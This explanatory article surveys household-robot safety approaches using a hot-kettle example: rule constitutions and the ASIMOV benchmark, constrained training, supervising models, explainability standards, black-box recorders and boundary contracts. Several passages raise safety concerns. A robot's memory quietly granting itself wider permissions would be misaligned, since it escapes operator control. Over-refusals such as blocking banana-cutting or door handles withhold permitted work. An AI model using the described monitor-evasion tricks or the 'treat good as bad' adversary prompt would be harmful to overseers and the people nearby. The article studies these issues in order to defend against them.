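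A robot that can correctly answer a question about boiling water must still see a person's hand, connect it with the hot water, choose another movement and make it in time. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that learned by copying demonstrations may have the fact that boiling water burns in its language backbone and still tip the kettle, because nothing in its training objective linked that fact to the action.

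### Rules generated from imagined accidents

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put in a model's prompt so that the model can check proposed actions against them. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human, can serve as a short constitution. Sermanet and colleagues wanted a constitution that covered rare everyday hazards, so they had AI models write the rules.

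The process starts with a frame from a video of ordinary chores, filmed by a robot or by a person wearing a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a change that makes the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new picture and, for each one, desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. For a picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". For a picture of a hand beside a mug, it might write a rule about checking under the spout before tilting a kettle.

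Thousands of rules generated this way overlap and sometimes conflict. Software therefore checks them one at a time and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict.

In the next step, called auto-amending, a language model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats the process on the amended rule. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that saves a patient, so the amendment tells the robot to minimise harm instead of avoiding all injury. A rule against pouring near hands might similarly gain an exception for someone holding out their own cup.

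The same process can also use injury reports. Sermanet and colleagues generated situations and safety questions from 338,265 cases recorded in 2023 by a surveillance system covering about 100 American hospitals. However, they tested only constitutions generated from pictures. One of these still raised Gemini's score on the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, roughly halving its errors. This suggests the rules apply beyond the scenes they were generated from, although this part of the test has only 163 human labels.

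### What the rise from 68.7% to 80.6% measures

The questions form the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests judgement without moving a robot. Each question describes a situation, often with a picture, and proposes an instruction. The model decides whether the instruction violates the model's constitution. The alignment rate is the share of these decisions that match human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. The validation set contains 2,273 actions or instructions and 1,140 human labels.

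One generated constitution of 32 rules scored 68.7%, and five rounds of amendment raised the score to 80.6%. Both scores are averages over a normal mode and an adversary mode. In normal mode, the model answers the questions without further instructions. In adversary mode, the prompt instructs it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted.

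| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

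In normal mode, the amended rules beat having no rules by only 3.1 percentage points, and the original 32 rules did worse than none. Even the small gain is uncertain, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage.

Constitutions help much more when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. A robot can follow a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without any sense of good and bad, so an attacker's order to swap the two has less effect. Vague rules protect less, because the model has to interpret them with the judgement the attacker has corrupted.

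Amendment also has drawbacks. It made the Three Laws worse in both modes and lengthened the 32 generated rules from about 3,000 characters to almost 34,000. The best constitution in the table runs to nearly 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel. A long prompt slows the model down, and a household is unlikely to read it.

That last problem matters because Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the rules. A factory might require robots to freeze when anyone comes near, while a hospital needs them to keep working around patients. Written rules can also help a small model that has to react quickly and may lack a larger model's safety knowledge.

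In a live video test, Gemini allowed a knife to cut a banana (violation score 0%) but blocked the same knife when a hand was on the board instead (92%). The kettle robot needs to make the same kind of distinction. In another trial, however, the model blocked anyone from cutting the banana because it classified the fruit as a fragile item. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision.

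*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) examines the trade-off between safety and usefulness in robots that push and pull on people and objects. Adding Asimov's First Law to the prompt reduced harm but also inhibited helpful skills that need force. Helping someone out of a chair, for instance, takes a firm pull that could hurt them in other circumstances.

Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every command from the main model before the body carries it out. They did not build the complete system, but they tested the checking step on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already obtained a harmful command. With no constitution and no special prompting, the checker caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven with some of the constitutions, and also without one when they prompted it to reason step by step and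 insisted that the situation was real. Because all seven commands were harmful, the test could not measure how often the checker would block a harmless one.

### Limiting harm during training

Constrained training changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The robot learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, and receives two separate scores. One measures progress on the task, and the other measures harm. In mathematical form, training looks for the policy that solves

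$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action. The reward $r$ might be 1 when the kettle reaches the table, and the cost $c$ might be 1 whenever hot water lands on someone. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts. The limit $d$ is the average cost the engineers will accept, so a limit of 0.01 allows one such accident per hundred trips.

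Training software can't search all policies directly, so it usually turns the limit into a price that it adjusts as it goes:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

$J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average total reward and the average total cost from the first formula. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The software runs the current policy for a while and measures its cost. If the cost exceeds $d$, the software raises $\lambda$, so that the next changes to the weights favour caution. If the cost is below $d$, it lowers $\lambda$, so that the next changes favour reward more.

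Engineers could instead choose a fixed penalty, but they would have to guess its size. Suppose a fast policy delivers the kettle on 95% of trips and causes 0.05 accidents per trip, while a careful one delivers it on 90% and causes 0.008. With a reward of 1 per delivery and a penalty of 1 per accident, the fast policy scores higher, at 0.900 against 0.892. A limit of 0.01 accidents per trip would rule out the fast policy regardless of its delivery rate.

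SafeVLA, a 2025 project from Peking University, applied this approach to vision-language-action models. The researchers deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour in simulated homes, then trained the model by reinforcement learning under a limit on safety cost. On long tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, they reported about 84% less accumulated safety cost than with the best earlier method. Task success rose slightly. Some unsafe behaviour remained, but the result is good evidence that a model can become much safer without getting worse at its job.

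The limit applies to an average, which is a serious weakness in a home. A robot that carries a kettle four times a day and meets a limit of 0.01 accidents per trip could still scald someone every 25 days. The accidents could also all happen to the same person. If a child is in the kitchen on 1% of trips, a policy that scalds the child on each of those trips meets the limit exactly.

Engineers also have to define the cost function. A simulator can easily count collisions, but to count scalds it must track where the water goes, how hot it is and whom it touches. Engineers who want to cover every household danger face the same endless list as those who write rules for a filter. They could use a language model to judge each attempt, but then the trained policy would inherit that model's mistakes.

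### A reasoning model that stops the robot

Google DeepMind also uses one model to supervise another. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a setup in which the developer registers the VLA and any other controls as tools, which are functions that the reasoning model, ER 2, can call. Cameras stream video to ER 2, which checks each step and can retry one that failed.

ER 2 uses the same loop when someone comes too close. It calls a safety tool to stop the robot, keeps monitoring the video, and restarts the work once the area is clear. Hansen and Xu report that this worked with a humanoid. Parada adds that the company has a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for abilities such as refusing unsafe tool calls and asking a person for help when uncertain.

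A supervisor of this kind could in principle use the meaning of a scene as well as distances. If a child reached for the mug while the kettle was tilting, the supervisor could stop the pour even though the arm was moving slowly and correctly, and the VLA would not need to have learned about scalding.

Timing errors limit what the supervisor can prevent. Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 finds the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A kettle pouring 50 millilitres a second would release almost 50 more in that time. ER 2 is better suited to noticing a person crossing the room than to catching a kettle that has begun to slip. It was weaker at judging how far a task had progressed, placing video frames in the correct stage, out of five, 57.4% of the time.

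Google DeepMind does not offer this supervision as a certified safeguard. It describes the way its earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models stopped for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it prohibits safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read literally, that rules out relying on ER 2 to keep a hot kettle away from a child. Developers access the model through an online interface, so this form of supervision also needs an internet connection.

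### Guidance while the robot moves

According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses "inference-time reasoning guidance" to steer around hazards in real time without always having to stop. Inference time is when a trained model is running, so this guidance changes the robot's movements but not the model's weights.

Researchers have a standard way of doing this with flow-matching decoders, which refine random numbers into a movement. At each refinement step $k$, they add a small push away from danger:

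$$a^{k+1} = a^k + \eta\big[v_\theta(a^k,o,l) - w\,\nabla_a C(a^k,o)\big]$$

The unfinished movement is $a^k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The network's output $v_\theta$ points toward movements that suit the observation $o$ and the instruction $l$. The function $C$ estimates how hazardous the movement would be, and its gradient $\nabla_a C$ gives the direction in which the hazard increases fastest. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the push in the opposite direction. If a hand were beside the mug, the kettle's path would bend away from the hand as the decoder forms the path.

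Google has not published enough detail to show whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses this formula. The word "reasoning" suggests that the model's analysis of the scene helps identify the hazard.

Guidance acts earlier than a safety filter and can keep the movement closer to those the policy has learned, but it lacks the filter's mathematical guarantee. If $w$ is too small or $C$ does not account for the hand, the policy can still produce the dangerous movement.

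NDTV reports Google's claim that guidance raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around nearby people. Google credits the guidance for the rise, so the baseline is presumably the same model without guidance, but the article does not confirm this or give the starting rates. It is also unclear whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points. If half the tasks near people were completed safely without guidance, a 43% relative increase would bring the rate to about 72%, while a 43-point increase would bring it to 93%. At either rate, some tasks near people would still not be completed safely.

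Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Google also trained the new model to recognise people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical risks. Google claims that the software can refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help. Vikas Sindhwani, who leads the company's robot safety team and is one of Sermanet's co-authors, believes that moving from screens to physical action greatly increases the risk.

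### Layers around the model

Google DeepMind does not expect the model's understanding to be enough. It compares its safety framework to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, labelled semantic, physical and operational safety. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when a hazard passes through all three slices. For the kettle robot, a semantic safeguard could stop it from pouring over a hand, a physical one could limit the arm's speed, and an operational one could keep an unproven model out of homes with small children.

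The company therefore agrees with Barez that a robot needs protection outside the learned model. But it also treats the model's improved judgement as a safeguard, which may be the only one against hazards such as scalding when nobody has written a suitable rule.

Extra checks help less when they tend to fail together. If a semantic check and a physical filter each miss 5% of hazards independently, both miss one hazard in 400. If the same fault causes every miss, both miss one in 20. For example, if a robot uses one camera both to recognise a hand and to measure its distance, steam from a kettle could fog the lens and make both checks fail.

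## The view that a robot must be able to explain its actions

Suppose steam fogs the kettle robot's camera and hot water lands on its owner's hand. The maker has to find out whether the camera missed the hand, the model underestimated the danger, or the safety filter failed to act. The arm's path could look the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair, and the rest of the fleet may share it. Some engineers and regulators therefore argue that a robot must be able to explain its actions, and that good test scores are no substitute.

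*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) is a white paper on robots for hazardous places, written partly by staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator. It says people should be able to understand why software took a decision and verify that it will decide correctly in all circumstances. It also argues that developers should choose a decision-making method the way they would choose a programming language for a safety-critical system, with ease of checking as a key factor. Machine learning does poorly by that standard. If developers use it anyway, for example to interpret camera images, the white paper recommends placing a "governor" that is easier to analyse between its output and the motors.

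If a robot stops halfway across the kitchen and doesn't explain why, its operator has to guess whether to wait, restart it or take the kettle away. An investigator who has only a record of the arm's path can describe an accident but may never find its cause. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in VentureBeat's *Should self-driving cars come with black box recorders?* (2022), says that failures currently produce "a lot of shoulder shrugs".

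A regulator has the hardest job because the situations that matter most may not have happened yet, and test results cover only the situations somebody tested. If the regulator can read the rule a robot uses to make decisions, they can work out what it would do in a kitchen where it was never tested.

### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

An explanation that is useful to one person can be useless to another. A guest walking past the kettle robot at one metre per second covers three metres while it speaks a three-second sentence, so a light, a sound or a visibly slowing arm would serve them better.

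The operator has a little longer to read an explanation. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of how to govern robots and similar systems, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend showing operators the robot's current state and safety mode in real time. A twenty-word explanation takes about five seconds to read, and a robot that moves in one-second chunks would complete five more chunks in that time. The robot should therefore pause before it explains, or show something much shorter.

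Investigators and regulators can wait, but they need far more detail. The times in this table are rough estimates based on how fast people move and how long such work tends to take.

| Audience | Main question | Useful form | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Is it about to move toward me? | Light, sound or visible slowing | Under a second |
| Operator | Should I step in? | Current mode, next step, one short reason | Seconds |
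| Investigator | What caused the accident? | Time-stamped record and playback | Days to weeks |
| Regulator | Will it decide safely in untested cases? | Readable rules, test evidence, details of training data | Months |

### The graded requirements of IEEE 7001

The engineers' association IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 7001, that sets separate transparency requirements for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency for each audience, from minimally acceptable to stringent, and a level 0 for no transparency.

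In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft standard they helped to write. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Each level on its five scales names a property that an assessor can find present or absent. For robots, two of the scales run roughly as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
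|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
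| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators builds on the one below it, but a maker can offer users level 2 without level 1. For certifiers, the lowest level requires documents that show how the maker tested the system. Higher levels may require source code and, for learning systems, details of where the training data came from. For the public, the lowest level requires a machine to identify itself as a machine. China's industry ministry has proposed a similar rule for humanoids, which would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

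A maker can easily comply with IEEE 7001 because level 1 for a single audience is enough, so a kettle robot with a decent manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading. They want makers to assess the risks, choose a level for each audience, and state those levels. In their example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, they require only level 3 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a kettle robot that takes open-ended instructions and runs on a learned policy should meet levels 4 and 5.

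At level 4, however, the robot has to log its reasons, and a VLA that turns images directly into movements does not store any. The drafters knew neural networks would be a problem, and they debated whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behaviour. They also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough, because an explanation adds an interpretation that may be wrong.

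### Goals, beliefs and plans that people can read

The most direct solution is to build a robot that acts on reasons. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which a belief-desire-intention program makes the high-level decisions. Its beliefs are logical statements about the robot and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Developers write a set of plans in advance, and the program selects one based on its beliefs. Neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images.

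All information in the robot also goes to a central unit, which contains the decision program and the Explainer. The Explainer stores each sensor reading, the belief it led to and the plan that belief triggered. In the paper's example, a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store drives to waypoint C instead of B. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can trace the change of plan to an obstacle on the way to B and show the operator the picture of it.

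The Explainer can also answer questions about actions the robot has not taken. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to a point beside a waste drum. The Explainer has the decision program try the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that blocks it, and reports that the point is too close to the drum. Inspectors could test safety rules this way before anyone connects the software to a robot. Because the plans are explicit, engineers can also use a program to check whether every possible sequence of decisions satisfies a required property.

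The kettle robot might have a plan to put a hot kettle on the nearest clear surface if a person comes within 1.5 metres of its path. If the owner asks why the kettle is back on the counter, the Explainer would find the plan, the two beliefs that triggered it (the kettle is hot, a person is near) and the camera frame that led to the second belief. If the frame shows a coat hanging on a chair, the owner knows that the plan was fine but the robot mistook the coat for a person.

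But the explanation covers only the plan, not how the VLA executes it. The robot could explain why it chose to carry the kettle, but not why its wrist tilted five degrees too far on the way. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built their design, so nobody knows how much of a household robot's behaviour would fit into plans written beforehand.

### A simple copy of a neural policy

Engineers who already have a neural policy can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that approximates it. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

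For the kettle robot, they could run the policy on 10,000 simulated trips and describe each moment in readable terms, such as the distance to the nearest person and whether the gripper is full. They would sort the movements into a few classes, such as carry on, slow down and stop, and fit a tree that predicts the policy's class. One branch might read: if a person is within 1.2 metres and the gripper is full, stop. The engineers would then measure the tree's fidelity, its rate of agreement with the policy, on $N$ new moments:

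$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(\phi(o_i)) = c(\pi_\theta(o_i))\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the robot's observation, $\phi$ turns it into the readable description, $g$ is the tree, and $c$ gives the class of the policy's movement. The bold 1 is one when the two sides agree and zero otherwise.

A tree with 99% fidelity can still be wrong every time a child is nearby, if those moments make up only 1% of the total. The tree also can't include anything missing from the description, such as colour. If the policy slows down for red, and the children in the simulator all wear red, the tree will show distance as the reason for slowing.

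This weakness is the core of the argument for models that are interpretable by design. A surrogate that sometimes disagrees with the policy gives false explanations in those cases, and if it always agreed, it could replace the policy. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore want developers to design in explainability from the start, as they do with safety.

Logical rules can serve the same purpose as a tree. Bianchi and colleagues used software to learn such rules from fewer than 800 recorded runs of a simulated robot that collects valuable rocks and avoids worthless ones. People supplied only the terms used in the rules, such as the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable. The group has also used the approach to explain black-box policies for self-driving cars.

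### Image maps and counterfactuals

An image map marks the parts of a camera picture that affected an action. One way to make it is to cover one patch of the picture at a time, run the policy again and measure how much the movement changes:

$$S_j = \big\|\pi_\theta(o) - \pi_\theta(o^{(j)})\big\|$$

The score $S_j$ is the importance of patch $j$, and $o^{(j)}$ is the observation with that patch covered. If a policy samples its movements at random, engineers have to fix the random numbers so that only the picture changes. If the computer processes the patches one at a time, a 16 by 16 grid at 250 milliseconds per run takes 64 seconds per map, which is fine for an investigator but far too slow for an operator.

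The map shows which regions the policy was sensitive to, but not how it interpreted them. A bright spot on a child's hand is equally consistent with a policy that is avoiding the hand and one that has mistaken it for the mug.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to a situation that would have led to a different action. In mathematical form, the search looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\pi_\theta(x')) \ne c(\pi_\theta(x))$$

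where $x$ is the actual situation and $x'$ the changed one. The result might be that the robot would have kept pouring if the hand had been four centimetres further from the mug. This suits the way people ask, since they often want to know why a robot did one thing instead of another. The difficulty is to keep $x'$ realistic. Software that searches over raw pixels can find a faint speckle that flips the action and explains nothing, so engineers usually let it move only whole objects in a simulator.

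### Reasoning written before the movement

Some newer models produce words on the way to a movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that writes a short text about the instruction and the scene, adds it to its own input and then outputs the action. If $z_t$ is the text, the model from the first section becomes a product of two steps:

$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l) = \pi_\theta(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l, z_t)$$

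The first factor covers the text the model writes, and the second covers the movement given that text. In one published example, the text gives the next step as picking up a purple water bottle with the right hand and describes the motion as "right hand power grasps". After a ball has gone into a bag, the text moves on to the next object, so an observer can see that the model has detected the success. A separate model plans the larger task. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instruct the VLA to pack a rain jacket.

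Google DeepMind claims that people can inspect these texts to predict the robot's next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. The texts could plausibly help an operator, who would have a moment to object after reading that the robot is about to lift the kettle. The published samples are less useful to an investigator, because they describe what the robot will do next but rarely why.

The second factor also contains the camera images, $o_{\le t}$, so the movement can depend on things the text leaves out. To check whether such explanations match the real cause, researchers test the texts, examine the models' internal features and run trials with users.

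### A flight recorder for robots

A robot that explains its actions badly can still record them well. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, the user's instructions, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

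According to Robohub (2022), the project behind the draft built and tested recorders for two research robots, e-puck and MIRO. *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (2023) describes a recorder for GARMI, a humanoid that assists in healthcare. The requirements for that recorder came partly from interviews and fieldwork.

The draft suggests recording one motor reading every two seconds and one picture every ten. That might be enough for a slow companion robot, but a dropped kettle lands in under half a second, so the whole accident could happen between two readings.

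A faster recorder needs more storage. Suppose the kettle robot logs 60 values, such as the position, speed and force of 20 joints, at 4 bytes each and 500 times a second:

$$60 \times 4 \times 500 = 120{,}000 \text{ bytes per second} \approx 10.4 \text{ GB per day}$$

Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, reserves 60 GB for logged data and deletes the oldest files first, according to the company's *Data Buffer Overview*. That would hold almost six days of the kettle robot's joint data. Three cameras at a modest 4 megabits per second each would add about 130 GB a day and cut the period to ten hours. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data and those in cars as little as 30 seconds.

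Robots can rarely send all their data to their maker. Foxglove's *Best practices for recording and uploading robotics data*, a software vendor's guide, notes that robots may record over a gigabyte per second at sites that can upload only 10 to 100 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, a gigabyte takes 80 seconds to send.

Engineers can save space by recording less, but they then have to decide before an accident what will matter. The prototype recorder in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), which runs on a cheap single-board computer called a Raspberry Pi, skips readings that have barely changed. Another option is to keep only the half-minute around an event, as cars do. A car crash produces a jolt that can trigger the saving, but a scald or a near miss with a child may produce no unusual reading. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors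 on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that its developers want to log everything, ideally without loss. They find live supervision stressful and prefer to replay a run afterwards with a time slider and a 3D reconstruction.

Yang and colleagues propose recording at least seven fields for every safety-relevant event: the time, the sensor observation or a secure reference to it, the estimated state of the scene, the action the policy proposed, the action after the safety filter, the operating mode, and the exact hardware and software versions. They want a team to show before release that no field is missing from a sample of critical events, and to replay an incident within a set time.

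An investigator could use this record to narrow down the cause of the scald. If the estimated state contains no hand, the perception software missed it. If it does contain the hand and the filter passed the policy's action unchanged, either the filter failed or its rules did not cover scalding. The record would also show that the VLA proposed to pour over a hand, but not why.

A recorder in a home also films the family. Yang and colleagues don't want makers to keep every raw video stream indefinitely, and the Chinese proposal would require deletion within fixed periods. Those periods have to be long enough for someone to report an injury.

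The records also need protection from the maker, who may be a party to the dispute. Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic checksum for their recorder, which detects accidental damage but would not stop someone from editing a record and computing a new checksum. A digital signature made inside the recorder would be better.

### Do explainable designs perform worse?

One objection is that a robot allowed to act only on reasons people can read will lose the abilities that made it worth buying. Developers adopted neural policies because nobody could write down rules for grasping a wet handle or folding a towel. Explanations also take time. If a model writes 40 words or word fragments before the robot moves, at 100 a second, the robot waits 0.4 seconds.

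Most of the available measurements suggest that robots perform better when they write out their reasoning. When Google DeepMind switched on written reasoning in its vision-language-action (VLA) model, the model made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. The company attributes this to replacing one hard translation, from a long instruction to joint movements, with two easier ones. The test compared the model with and without written reasoning on real robots, but the company ran it on its own model and measured progress on tasks rather than safety.

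The rules that Bianchi and colleagues extracted let a planning program run far fewer simulations before each step. The program performed about as well as it did with rules written by experts, and the extracted rules still worked on grids larger than those they came from. The same group compared ways of detecting faults in Pepper, a service robot. A method that traces how signals influence one another, and so gives some indication of a fault's cause, reached an F1 score of 95%, against 90% for deep learning. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught.

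None of these results shows a fully readable controller matching a VLA at physical manipulation. Collecting rocks on a grid is much simpler than pouring tea, and written reasoning leaves the network that moves the arm as opaque as before. The objection seems weak for decisions about what to do, but strong for the fine control of movement. A maker could use explicit plans to decide whether to pour near a person and leave the wrist movement to the VLA. The robot would pause briefly before pouring, which is an acceptable delay when handling boiling water.

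## The view that deployment itself must be controlled

An explanation of why the kettle robot paused applies only to the model that was running at the time. If the maker replaces that model a week later, test results for the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones. People who want to control deployment start from this problem. They doubt that anyone will ever fully verify a robot's model, so they want someone to decide which version may do which tasks, in which places, and who is responsible for the result.

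This kind of control can reduce harm without improving the model. Suppose 1,000 robots each carry a kettle of hot water four times a day and drop it once in 1,000 trips. Together they will drop four kettles a day on average. If someone is within splashing distance on one trip in ten, a drop will endanger a person about every two and a half days. If the maker allows the robots to carry only cold water, they will drop the kettles just as often, but the water won't scald anyone.

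Makers already set some limits on deployment. Google DeepMind, for example, excluded mobile robots from the scope of its on-board model. Deployment is harder to control when a robot's abilities grow after someone has authorised its use.

### A contract that stays fixed while the robot learns

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle that case. It points out that an operator grants permission on the day of delivery, for the abilities the robot has then. ASPIRE, a research system from NVIDIA, writes new robot skills from records of its own attempts and keeps those that pass its tests. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no person involved, and the published design doesn't limit what the new skills may do.

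Engineers usually identify software by its version number or by a hash, a short string computed from a file. The string changes if anything in the file changes, so a hash of a robot's model weights goes out of date as soon as the robot learns something. A name or serial number stays valid, but only because it contains no information about the model. Qin and colleagues therefore attach the robot's identity to its permissions.

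The operator first writes a machine-readable "boundary contract". The contract lists what the robot is for, what it may not do, what authority and capabilities it has, how its memory is organised, which bodies it may run on, who may update it and how auditors can check it. A contract for the kettle robot might allow it to carry containers of up to two kilograms on the ground floor and forbid it to handle knives.

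Software then computes a hash of the contract and enters it in a public log. This hash, called the identity digest, is the robot's lasting identity. It is not computed from the weights, so they can change every night without affecting it.

While the robot works, a monitor outside the model intercepts every action the model proposes. The monitor works out what the action would affect, whatever the action is called, and allows it only if the contract permits that effect. A signed log records each allowed action so that an investigator can later match it to the contract in force at the time.

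Some changes fit inside the contract, and the robot can make them alone. Any change that would widen the contract needs the operator's cryptographic signature, which also produces a new digest. Applied to the kettle robot, the scheme would work roughly like this:

| Change | Operator's signature | Identity digest |
|---|---|---|
| It learns a firmer grip on wet handles | Not needed | Stays the same |
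| It adds a skill that has only permitted effects | Not needed | Stays the same |
| It asks to handle knives | Needed | Changes |
| Its software moves to a robot with a different body | Needed | Changes |
| Another company's model replaces the current one | Needed | Changes |

A robot can most easily gain authority unnoticed through its memory. Qin and colleagues describe a robot that records that a glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower, which is harmless. If the robot generalises this into a rule to "override grip limits when uncertain", it has given itself a new permission. The same danger arises when robots share skills, so the receiving robot's contract determines what it may import, however trustworthy the sender. Deleting a bad memory removes its content but leaves a signed record.

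### What the monitor can enforce

Qin and colleagues tested four monitors with 32 attempts to get a forbidden action past them, for example by giving a protected file a second name. The monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% through. Two that examined a command's text or file paths let through 50% and 25%. The monitor that traced what each action touched as it ran let none through.

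This is encouraging for software, but the test involved no robot. The monitor tracked reads, writes and similar effects in a restricted set of commands. Qin and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if the monitor identifies effects correctly, and that nobody knows how to ensure this for unrestricted actions. The contract could reliably limit which rooms the kettle robot enters or which tools it picks up, but a rule against scalding would have the same perception problem as a safety filter.

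Qin and colleagues also tested whether an operator could check a model's behaviour from outside instead of relying on the contract. They asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, 24 questions about permissions. Both models answered all 24 correctly, so the test could not have revealed that a supplier had swapped one for the other. A longer test might distinguish them, but any fixed test covers only the behaviour it samples. This matters for robots that use a model in the cloud, because the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Qin and colleagues know of no robot accident caused by such a replacement.

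The scheme also depends on the person who holds the signing key. An owner who gets ten requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. The proposal includes a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits agreed beforehand, but it leaves open how many requests a person can judge properly. Nobody has yet followed a robot under such a contract through its whole service life and compared it with an ungoverned one. Qin and colleagues built the software they use as their main example, and they ask readers to consider this when weighing the example.

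### Releasing an update to a few robots first

A maker that sends a new version to every robot on the same day is testing it on every household at once. In a staged release, or canary release, the maker first sends it to a small group of robots and compares their stops, drops and near misses with those of robots still on the old version. If the new version does no worse, the maker sends it to a larger group; otherwise, it restores the old version (rollback).

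Suppose a fleet has 10,000 kettle robots making four trips a day, and a new version scalds someone once in 10,000 trips. Released to all of them at once, it would cause about 28 scalds in the first week. If the maker starts with 100 robots, they make 2,800 trips that week, and there is only a 24% chance that the fault shows up at all:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2{,}800} \approx 0.24$$

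If nothing happens and the maker moves on to 1,000 robots for a week, the chance of a scald rises to 94%, with about three expected. Staging would probably catch the fault, but only after it had hurt people. The maker would do better to count near misses. If the robot spills water close to someone 50 times for every scald, the first 100 robots would produce about 14 such spills in their week, giving the maker enough evidence to stop the release before it reached more homes.

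The first group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. People who volunteer for early updates may be younger and less likely to have toddlers. A fault that appears only around toddlers would then pass the first stage, however long that stage lasted.

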